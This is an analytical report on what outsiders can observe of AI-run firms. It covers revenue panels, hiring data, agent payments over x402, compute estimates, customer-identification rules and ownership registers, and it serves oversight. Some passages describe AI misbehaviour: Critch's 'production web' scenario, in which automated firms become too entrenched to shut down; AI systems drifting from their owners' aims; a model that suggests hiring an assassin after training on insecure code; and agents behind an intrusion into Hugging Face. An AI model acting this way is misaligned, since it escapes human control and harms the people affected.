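Consumer-facing data could help an analyst study Polsia, even though the company has no shops and almost no staff. Its customers are mostly individuals, who probably pay by card. A random panel of 1 percent of cards would include about 100 of these customers, enough to estimate the total with a sampling error of around 10 percent. The analyst could also measure cancellations by following the same cards into the next month. The panel would reveal much less about the thousands of small businesses that Polsia's agents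 operate, since most would have too few customers to appear in it.

Records of Polsia's spending would have been harder to interpret. Broca paid Anthropic by usage and lost money on many accounts, so he switched to free open-source models from China. A business-spending panel that covered Polsia would have recorded falling payments to Anthropic, which an analyst might easily have mistaken for a loss of customers.

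### StyleFits and the steps that needed a person

Listen Labs, which sells software for interviewing users, gave an agent the goal of creating a viral app. Its article about the project, *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, is marketing but includes the costs and failures. The agent ran 2,000 interviews over two weeks to compare 100 ideas and test its designs. Its first product scored people's looks from a photograph, and 78 percent of those interviewed called the score harmful. The agent replaced it with StyleFits, which suggests outfits, haircuts and colors.

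StyleFits gained more than 400 paying users and earned $1,293, but spent $2,000 on advertisements on Meta's platforms. It earned about $3 per customer after spending about $5 on advertising to find each one. The agent also used 163.2 million tokens, which would cost about $650 to $3,300 at the list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the mix of input and output. The AI bill alone could therefore have exceeded the revenue.

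The agent could not open the advertising account because Meta asked for a selfie and an identity document. It also could not paste in the live keys that connected the app to Stripe, which processes payments, and Supabase, which hosts databases. It wrote instructions for these tasks, and the company's staff carried them out. Pasting text is easy for an agent, so the restriction on keys was probably a safeguard that a less careful company could remove. However, the company running the agent cannot waive Meta's identity check.

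Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, had to supply a legal identity for its San Francisco shop. The company signed a three-year lease and then let an agent called Luna choose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop. Luna also posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. But the shop's two full-time workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports.

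| | Revenue | People involved | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HurumoAI | None by spring 2026 | Ratliff and, for a time, an intern | Website, podcast, LinkedIn profiles until the bans |
| Polsia | $10 million run rate, according to its founder | The founder, an outside law firm and an infrastructure supplier | Website, customers' card payments, founder's statements |
| StyleFits | $1,293 | An intern who set the goal, and staff who did tasks the agent could not | Website, advertisements, a few hundred small payments |

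Each of these human steps leaves a record with another organization. Meta knows whose identity document it accepted, Stripe knows which bank account receives the money, and a landlord knows who signed the lease. A journalist normally cannot read these records, but a court or regulator can often demand them.

The records name the person or company that provided identification for the business, but that person or company may not be making the decisions. Andon Labs' lease would look the same if a human manager set the prices. One identity could also cover many businesses. If a platform ran a thousand agent-operated shops through one advertising account, Meta would hold one identity document for all of them.

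### Hiring data when a company has few employees

Investors who study business-to-business companies have long used hiring data to make up for the lack of shoppers. Data firms collect job advertisements, count the people whose online profiles name a company as their employer, and gather employees' reviews. An analyst can then turn headcount into a revenue estimate:

estimated revenue = number of employees × typical revenue per employee

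If similar software firms earn $200,000 per employee, a firm with 300 employees would have an estimated revenue of $60 million. The same method would give an estimate of $200,000 a year for Polsia, which has one person, or a fiftieth of its claimed run rate. Before the LinkedIn bans, HurumoAI's five artificial profiles would have led to an estimate of $1 million when the company had no revenue.

Ordinary AI companies cause much smaller errors. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller but had comparable valuations, so an analyst who valued them at the usual amount per employee would undervalue them by about a quarter. Kim and Koning studied nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up program Y Combinator, then tens of thousands of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's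 *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

Kim and Koning also found that the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15 percent lower in AI-native firms, while the share of engineers was 13 percent higher. An analyst who treats a lack of junior vacancies as a sign of trouble could therefore misjudge a healthy firm.

Start-up investors used to treat headcount growth as one of the main signs of momentum. UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that research on nearly 95,000 US start-ups found generative AI is weakening the link between the two, because firms can raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers. Headcount was already a noisy measure for these start-ups because they averaged 11 workers, so one hire or departure would change a typical firm's headcount by about 9 percent.

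When a company has one person, headcount says almost nothing about its revenue. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* analyzed companies with a single founder that had incorporated through its Atlas service. In their first six months, those in the top tenth earned about 61 times as much as the median in 2025, up from 34 times four years ago. Median early revenue fell 23 percent that year while revenue in the top tenth rose 19 percent. (A solo founder may later hire people, so these are not all one-person businesses.)

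*The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) reports that until 2022 the US Census Bureau assumed any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified it as an employer even if the owner reported working alone. Hindustan Times reports that Stripe found thousands of solo operators on its platform with revenue above $1 million, and that their number doubled between 2023 and 2025. Stripe can identify them because it processes their payments, but outsiders receive only the totals.

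Job advertisements and employee reviews fail in a similar way. A company that expands by running more agents has no vacancy to advertise, and agents don't write about their employer on review sites. An absence of advertisements could mean that the company is failing or that it is growing without hiring. Advertisements can also suggest growth that isn't happening. Luna's listings were for real jobs, but an agent could publish hundreds of fake ones at almost no cost.

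Some of the missing information appears in other companies' records. Walker (2026) observes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that start-ups are spending as much as before or more, but are moving money from payroll to AI tokens. A model provider or cloud company can therefore see growth that used to appear in hiring. But one firm may use ten times as many tokens as another for the same work, and a provider's record can end abruptly when a customer changes supplier, as Polsia did.

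### How one agent pays another

Many agents pay with their owner's card or through an account a person has set up. These methods are awkward for very small purchases. A card processor that charges 30 cents plus a percentage would take more than 30 times the price of a one-cent data request. A seller with thousands of automated customers also may not want to open an account for each one.

The US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402 in May 2025 as an alternative. It is an open protocol, meaning a public set of rules that any program can follow, and it takes its name from 402, the web's little-used code for "Payment Required". Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar. If an agent wants to buy a weather forecast for one cent, the exchange works as follows:

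1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The seller's server returns the 402 code with the price, the token it accepts, the network to use and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software checks that the price is within its spending limit. It signs an authorization for one cent with the private key to its wallet, and sends the request again with the authorization attached.
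4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the wallet's balance and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
5. Once the facilitator confirms the payment, the server sends the forecast and a receipt.

The whole exchange can take a few seconds, and neither side needs to know the other's name. The agent doesn't need a card, login or monthly invoice, so the sale wouldn't appear in web or card panels.

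Somebody still has to put money in the agent's wallet and set a spending limit, and a person or another program may have to approve larger payments. If the money came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange has a record of the buyer that the seller never sees.

### What a public ledger shows and hides

The ledger records the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the token and the time. Anyone can read it, and unlike a card panel it contains every payment made on that network. It doesn't show who owns the addresses, what the buyer received, or whether a person or an agent decided to pay.

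An investigator can sometimes find a seller's address by asking to buy something, because the server has to give the address in step 2. The ledger would then show everything that address has received, including payments from customers who aren't in any panel. If a company claimed $50,000 a month from agents and its only address had received $400, the claim would be in serious doubt. But a seller can use many addresses, or give each buyer a new one. It can also combine thousands of small purchases into one later payment, which makes them look like a single sale.

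A large total is much weaker evidence, because the same person can own both the paying and receiving addresses. Someone with $10 and two wallets could pass the money back and forth 10,000 times and create $100,000 of recorded payments. At a tenth of a cent per transfer, the fees would total $10. A seller might do this to climb a ranking or impress investors, and a speculator might do it to earn a network's rewards for active users. Developers testing their software also create payments that aren't sales.

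Analysts look for artificial trading by tracing where wallets got their money and whether it returns to the same place. Other common warning signs work poorly for agents. Thousands of identical payments at exact intervals would be suspicious in a market of human buyers, but an agent that buys a price update every minute produces the same pattern. A count of agent payments is therefore a poor measure of real sales unless someone has established that buyers and sellers are independent.

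A small simulation suggests why agents need something useful to buy. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six agents in artificial worlds where they spent "energy" each day and shut down if they ran out. In a world without productive work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and held elections but never transferred energy to one another, although they could. In 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, they made 86 transfers in total, though two of those worlds had none.

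Those transfers added up to about 135 units, against 944 units that the agents earned from puzzles. Most of the resources came from work that an outside program had checked, and trade only moved some of them between agents. In four further worlds, where energy no longer affected whether agents could continue, the agents made 36 promises of access to work, kept nine, and made one transfer. Anyone measuring trade from their messages would have greatly overestimated it. The experiment is too small and artificial to predict how real businesses will behave, but it supports checking completed transfers instead of relying on what agents report.

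### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes a "production web" scenario, or what could happen if automated companies came to trade mainly with each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, includes it among its forecasting scenarios.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software works well enough to replace many managers, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly prefer to deal with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities form a network with automated manufacturers, and the network eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. Software and robots replace most of the remaining workers.

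People benefit at first, because the companies sell them many cheap goods. But the systems in charge have learned to pursue production in their own industries, a goal only loosely connected to human welfare. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against their interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep using resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

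Critch argues that competition can push the whole system towards this outcome without any single company planning it, even if many different firms build and operate the software. The scenario therefore depends on owners and governments being unable to coordinate, or acting too late. The drift could stop much earlier if shareholders could still replace a company's software, or if regulators could require human approval for important decisions.

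In this scenario, the companies find banks too slow and switch to their own digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records that ordinary payments leave, and can learn little by auditing the companies. Consumer prices and sales still look excellent because the goods are cheap and plentiful, but most of the important transactions take place between companies.

### How far off such companies may be

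The trials of 2025 and 2026 give little evidence that a production web is close. Ratliff had to keep prompting his agents, StyleFits spent more on advertising than it earned, and Polsia's customers often left within a month. Kim and Koning's AI-native companies were smaller than their peers, but they still had employees and managers. The weekly pattern of token spending at Ramp's customers is also consistent with employees starting and supervising most of the work.

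Founders who do well alone often bring skills and contacts that an agent would lack. Claire Vo's software business has 100,000 users, and AI handles its marketing, sales and customer support. According to Hindustan Times, she told the Wall Street Journal that people underestimate how much of the work she did herself, and she hired an engineer after nine months alone. Another founder in the same article used AI to plan a consulting business that closed within months.

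These examples are better evidence about the present than about the next few years. HurumoAI began with agents from mid-2025, and problems such as poor memory may ease as the technology improves. Better software would not remove the legal obstacles, though. Under the ownership rules that apply to AI-run firms, even an agent that always reported its progress accurately would need a person or company to sign a lease.

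Outside checks can also fail long before a company becomes fully autonomous. Polsia's human founder makes the important decisions, yet an analyst relying on hiring data would learn almost nothing about the company's size.

### Where agent markets meet the human economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offer a reason to expect even a large agent economy to leave some evidence outside it. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, describes a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where agents trade. They use "permeability" for the extent to which events inside and outside these markets can affect each other. They argue that a completely sealed market would be useless to people, so agent markets will always meet the human economy at some points.

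Their main concern is that a crisis could spread through these points, as it might if automated trading caused a crash. But the same points are useful to an investigator, because the party on the human side has its own reasons to keep records, and the agents cannot alter those records simply by changing their own. An exchange that turns tokens into dollars checks identities and reports to tax authorities. An electricity supplier meters what it delivers so it can bill for it. A worker remembers who gave the instructions, and a customer can say whether the goods arrived.

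Harm caused by agents can also leave a public record, because the victim may disclose it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Records of payments between agent-run firms and the rest of the economy may still reveal little about business among those firms. Suppose two agent-run firms sell each other $10 million of services in a month and together convert $200,000 into dollars to pay for computing. Their bank's records would show only that the firms had $200,000 to spend on something outside. The bank could not tell whether the $10 million represented valuable work or the same money passing back and forth.

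Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to keep dealing with people and traditional businesses in ordinary currencies, even if agents also have a currency of their own. Those dealings would leave evidence for outsiders, but there would be less of it in Critch's scenario, where power plants, builders and suppliers of materials come to belong to the same automated network and buying electricity or steel no longer involves an independent human seller. The network's remaining contact with the outside would be its sales to people, its use of land and water, and whatever taxes and inspections governments still enforced. Outsiders could measure the land and water use without the companies' help, but they would learn much less about who had decided on it and why.

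## What outsiders could still see of an AI-run firm without shops, apps or staff

Suppose an AI-run firm checks claims for 40 insurance companies. Each insurer pays it $5 million a year, so its revenue is $200 million. It spends $120 million of that renting AI chips from large cloud providers. Three human officers sign the contracts and tax returns, and AI systems do everything else. The firm is invented, but the chip prices and power ratings are real.

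Consumer-facing data would contain nothing useful about this firm, because the insurers' software sends claims through an API, no shopper pays the firm, and its registered office may be a lawyer's address. Hiring data would be misleading. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, a headcount of three implies revenue of $600,000, less than 1/300 of the actual figure.

A business-spending panel is more likely to detect the firm. If it contains a random 1 percent of companies, it has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.99^40) of including at least one of the 40 insurers. If one insurer appeared, multiplying its $5 million by a hundred would give an estimate of $500 million, two and a half times the true figure.

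A panel of large companies would give a much more accurate estimate. If it covered 15 percent of such insurers, the share of the Fortune 500 that YipitData's enterprise panel covers, it would include about six of the firm's customers. The standard error would fall from 157 percent of revenue to 38 percent, and a typical estimate would be between about $125 million and $275 million. These figures assume that the firm's name appears in the insurers' books, which it might not if the insurers bought its service through a cloud marketplace.

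### The size of its computing

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the market price of an Nvidia H100 chip at $2.82 an hour. The chip's power rating is 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). To estimate a whole system's demand, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 for the other computing equipment. It then multiplies by the data center's PUE, which averaged 1.14 at specialized AI sites in 2023. If the firm rents its chips around the clock:

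- number of chips = $120 million ÷ ($2.82 × 8,760 hours) = about 4,860
- IT power = 4,860 × 700 watts × 1.82 = about 6.2 MW
- facility power = 6.2 MW × 1.14 = about 7.1 MW

The firm would use about 0.75 percent of the Abilene campus's 824 MW of IT power, or 0.5 percent of the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data center.

The firm looks small at any plausible rental price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports a median price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, and $5.45 for the newest group. With $120 million, the firm could rent about 8,600 chips for a year at the lower price or 2,500 at the higher one. If the newest chips draw as much power as those at Abilene, the firm's IT power would be about 11 MW in the first case and 5 MW in the second, or 0.6 to 1.3 percent of Abilene's.

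Nobody could pick out that share in a satellite image. The firm might instead rent no chips and pay an AI developer by the token. Its work would then run on machines that also served thousands of other customers, and the data center's operator might never learn the firm's name.

Counterparties' filings would not help either. A $120 million cloud bill would reach the 10 percent disclosure threshold only if the provider's revenue were $1.2 billion or less, and listed insurers would not have to publish what they pay the firm.

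### If the firm were larger, or owned its data center

A firm a hundred times larger would have $20 billion of revenue and spend $12 billion on computing. The table compares it with the original firm and with a firm of the original size that owns its data center.

| Signal | Original firm | A hundred times larger, still renting | Original size, owning its data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, app and location data | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
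| Random 1 percent business panel | 33% chance of including a customer | 33% with 40 larger customers; near certainty with 4,000 | 33% chance |
| Suppliers' filings | Only a supplier with revenue of $1.2 billion or less must report it | Only a supplier with revenue of $120 billion or less must report it | No rental bill to report |
| Satellite images and permits | Hidden among other tenants | 619 MW, possibly spread over many shared buildings | A 6.2 MW building with a land deed and probably permits |
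| Headcount of three | Implies revenue of $600,000 | Implies revenue of $600,000 | Implies revenue of $600,000 |

Revenue growth would make a panel more accurate only if it came from new customers rather than higher spending by existing ones. If the firm had 4,000 insurers paying $5 million each, a 1 percent panel would include about 40 of them, and the standard error would be 16 percent. If it had only 40 insurers paying $500 million each, its revenue would be the same, but the panel would miss all of them two times out of three.

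The larger firm's computing would need 619 MW of IT power, almost as much as Microsoft's site in Atlanta, the fifth largest that Epoch AI lists. But if the firm rented capacity at 30 sites, it would use only about 21 MW at each. Its $12 billion bill would also be too small for Microsoft to report, because it would be less than 10% of Microsoft's revenue, which is well above $120 billion.

Owning a data center would leave more local evidence. A 6.2 MW site would cost about $235 million at Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so there might be a lender as well as a land deed and a power connection. The firm would also have to answer the EIA's proposed annual survey of sites of 1 MW or more. But an investigator would need an idea of where to look, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly leaves out US sites below roughly 100 MW.

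Outsiders would easily notice a firm that was a hundred times larger and owned a single campus, and they could estimate its computing fairly well.

### Four separate questions

An investigator might want to know whether the firm exists, how large it is, what it does and who directs it. They can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Outsiders can most easily establish that the firm exists. A registry entry shows that someone has formed the company, and an insurer confirming from its own office that an invoice is genuine shows that the company has done business. But much of the revenue reported by Wirecard, a real company, apparently did not exist.

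Most of the outside signals measure the firm's size, with errors that range from tolerable to enormous. They reveal much less about what the firm does, since the same 4,860 chips could check insurance claims or train a new model. The insurers could describe the service they bought, but not what the firm did with any spare capacity.

None of these signals shows who directs the firm. As with Andon Labs' lease, the officers' names would be on every contract no matter who chose the terms. Even an investigator who could read every payment would see only how the firm used its money and would have to infer who made the decisions.

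### Who holds the missing records

Much of the information outsiders lack is already on file somewhere. Access rules vary by country, and the table outlines those in the United States.

| Holder | What it would know about the firm | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Who opened and pays for the account, which chips it uses and when | Investigators with a subpoena for billing details; they generally need a warrant for stored content |
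| Banks | Who can sign for the account, who pays the firm and whom it pays | Prosecutors, regulators and parties to a lawsuit, usually through a subpoena or court order |
| Tax authorities | Income, costs and wages that the firm declares | Tax officials; other criminal investigators usually need a court order |
| Company registries | Legal name, address and, in some places, directors or owners | Anyone, for the public part |
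| Customers | What they ordered, received and paid | Anyone may ask, but normally only a court or regulator can compel an answer |

Each record holder would have only part of the evidence. The firm's bank would see $200 million arrive from 40 insurers and $120 million leave for cloud providers, but not what the chips had computed. The cloud providers would know how heavily the chips were used, but not whether anyone had paid for the results. SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trading because one exchange had recorded the orders, whereas an investigator of this firm would have to combine records from several holders, probably under different legal powers.

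Lenders and investors have no such powers, but they can bargain for access before they hand over money. A lender could make its loan conditional on the right to read the firm's bank statements and call its customers. That precaution would have cost little in the telecom receivables case.

### Identifying the customers of computing providers

Governments have started to treat rented computing somewhat like banking, where companies must know who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to identify the customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, according to Security Magazine. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for this kind of rule, saying that Chinese entities had used restricted computing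 through the cloud undetected.

The department took a different approach in November 2026, when its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released a rule meant to stop foreign companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

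The rule requires a supplier to get a license before shipping advanced chips to a data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country (the law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The imagined firm rents more than six times that many.

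Suppliers are expected to keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten says that if the data center won't provide this information, the government will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says operators may also need to learn about their customers' customers.

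Chipmakers may also end up with some of these records. The Information reported that Nvidia now asks smaller cloud companies who their customers are before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment.

These checks would reveal little about the imagined firm if its owners were American. A data center's operator would confirm only where the firm's parent was based, because the rule does not cover whether people or AI systems make the decisions. Even a Chinese-owned firm might not trigger the rule by its size, because the limit applies to one data center or a group of linked ones. Seven unlinked sites with about 690 chips each would all fall below it.

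The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

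Critics have objected to broader customer identification duties on grounds of cost, privacy and avoidance. Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the 2024 proposal potentially burdensome in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They noted that it would cover services that look up domain names or deliver copies of web pages, as well as rented servers.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes a broader case against requiring AI companies to identify and monitor their customers. It argues that records of customers' security work would show a thief which firms had unrepaired weaknesses, and that dishonest customers would lie, divide their work among several accounts or run freely available models on their own machines. On cost, it cites US bank-reporting rules, which in one year cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports,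 but only 275 investigations by the tax authority.

The bank comparison is a weaker objection than it looks, because it counts only one agency's investigations. The objections are also strongest for small accounts, which are numerous and easy to split. A cloud provider with a $120 million customer already knows who signed the contract, so recording that customer's owners would add little cost. A duty limited to very large customers would avoid most of the expense and intrusion that the Cato Institute describes, although customers could still divide their purchases between providers.

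### Registers of owners

Registers of beneficial owners exist because one company can own another, and the public record may show only the first company in the chain. The US Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The register was open to law enforcement agencies but not to the public.

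The law exempted large operating companies, but only those with more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in sales. The imagined firm has 40 times the required sales but only three officers, so it would probably have had to report. In March 2025, however, FinCEN removed the requirement for companies formed in the United States, so an AI-run firm formed in Delaware would not have had to report. The requirement remained for foreign companies registered to do business in the country, but they no longer had to report American owners.

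The Treasury presented the change as relief for small businesses. The burden was widespread, since FinCEN had expected more than 30 million companies to report. Privacy is also a serious objection. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the general public, because public access interfered too much with owners' private lives.

Companies can also easily give registers false information. A company can name a relative or a paid stand-in as its owner, and an official who checks that person's passport will find that it is genuine. Even an honest entry might not help much with an AI-run firm, because it would name the human owners without showing whether they took any part in running the business.

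### Software that nobody owns

A register also depends on somebody owning the firm. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers what should happen if an automated business outlasts the record of its owner. His example is a newsletter whose software gathers articles, emails subscribers, collects payments and carries out its own contracts. If the ownership record were lost, the newsletter could keep running. The government would struggle to tax the newsletter's income, so the newsletter could undercut competitors that paid tax.

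Fagan proposes that software should usually belong to its creator if the creator can be traced, and that software on a server only one person or company uses should belong to that user. If the code is in a large provider's cloud and its owner can't be traced, he would give it to the first party that obtains decrypted access and takes custody of it. Where taking control would cost more than the software is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

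A bounty would give people a reason to search for ownerless software, which none of the disclosure rules do. It could also reward someone for breaking into an account that turned out to have an owner, so a court or agency would first need to rule that the account had no owner. The problem is mostly hypothetical for now. Fagan notes that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion.

### Identifiers for AI agents

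Another proposal would attach an identity to each agent rather than to each company. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiable credentials in the infrastructure they think a large agent economy would need. In one possible design, an issuer such as a payment company checks who operates an agent and signs a digital certificate. The agent's software attaches it to every order, and the seller verifies the signature and checks that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the certificate.

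If the imagined firm and its customers used such certificates, an investigator with access to the messages could tell which orders came from agents and who operated them. Without certificates, an order from an insurer's agent may look exactly like one from an ordinary program.

The same feature threatens privacy. If a person's AI assistant showed one identifier to every shop, the shops could combine their records into a history of that person's purchases. The issuer could supply a different identifier for each shop, but investigators would then need the issuer's help to link the identifiers. Small developers would have to pay for certificates, and sellers would need software to check them. An agent could also avoid the system by using a person's login, unless enough sellers refused orders without a certificate.

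A certificate would probably name the firm as the agent's operator. This would help an investigator link an unfamiliar agent to the firm, but it would not show who directs the firm.

### Why size is weak evidence of drift

Some people worry that an AI-run firm could drift from human direction, meaning that its AI systems would come to pursue aims its owners had not chosen. Rapid growth is evidence of drift only to the extent that firms that have drifted grow faster than others. Outsiders may be tempted to treat any rapid growth as a symptom because size is what they measure best.

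Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI-run firms have drifted, and that 60 percent of those at least triple their computing in a year, as do 20 percent of the other firms. The firms that triple would then include 60 that have drifted and 1,980 that haven't. A firm that tripled its computing would have about a 3 percent chance of having drifted, compared with 1 percent for all 10,000 firms.

These numbers are invented, but very fast growth is common in AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A firm that kept its share of new chips would therefore buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

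Drift can also occur without growth. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, emphasize that even the people who build an AI agent can't be sure what it is optimizing. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to suggest that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. An electricity meter would not have shown that change. Similarly, the imagined firm's AI systems could begin to reject valid claims while its chips, customers and revenue stayed the same.

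### Unexplained growth and automated customers

One could still argue that unexplained growth is a warning. Suppose the imagined firm's computing bill rises from $120 million to $360 million while the insurers keep paying $200 million. At least $160 million must come from somewhere else, such as investors, a loan, savings or undisclosed customers. That gap would deserve an inquiry even if nobody suspected drift, because it could also be a sign of fraud.

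The argument is therefore sound for anyone who can see both the computing bill and the accounts, such as an auditor, a lender or a regulator. Growth in computing looks unexplained to most outsiders because they can't see the reason for it. The firm might be training a new model with money from its shareholders, or preparing for a large customer that will start paying next year. The number of chips could also double with no change in the bill if rental prices halved.

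An inquiry would reveal more about who directs the firm than the growth did. The officers should be able to say who ordered the extra chips and what they are for. If the officers tell the AI systems to cancel the order and the cloud provider's next bill falls, that is fairly direct evidence that they control at least the firm's spending. If they first learned of the order from the investigator, there is good reason to worry, whatever the size of the bill.

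There is some theoretical support for treating a shift towards automated customers as a warning. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves unusually fast, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until all economic activity is AI producing AI and people consume nothing. The model does not estimate how likely this is, but it is a reason to watch how much of an AI-run firm's work eventually benefits people.

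The share of orders that come from agents is a poor measure of that. If the 40 insurers replaced the employees who send claims with agents, the automated share could rise from zero to 100 percent while the same policyholders received the same payments. If 40 agent-run firms with no human customers replaced the insurers, the orders and revenue might look the same.

An investigator could tell these cases apart by asking the firm's customers whom they serve. If half of the 40 customers served no people or ordinary businesses, even indirectly, a random sample of five would include at least one such customer about 98 percent of the time. The customers' names should come from the bank's record of who paid the firm, not from the firm.
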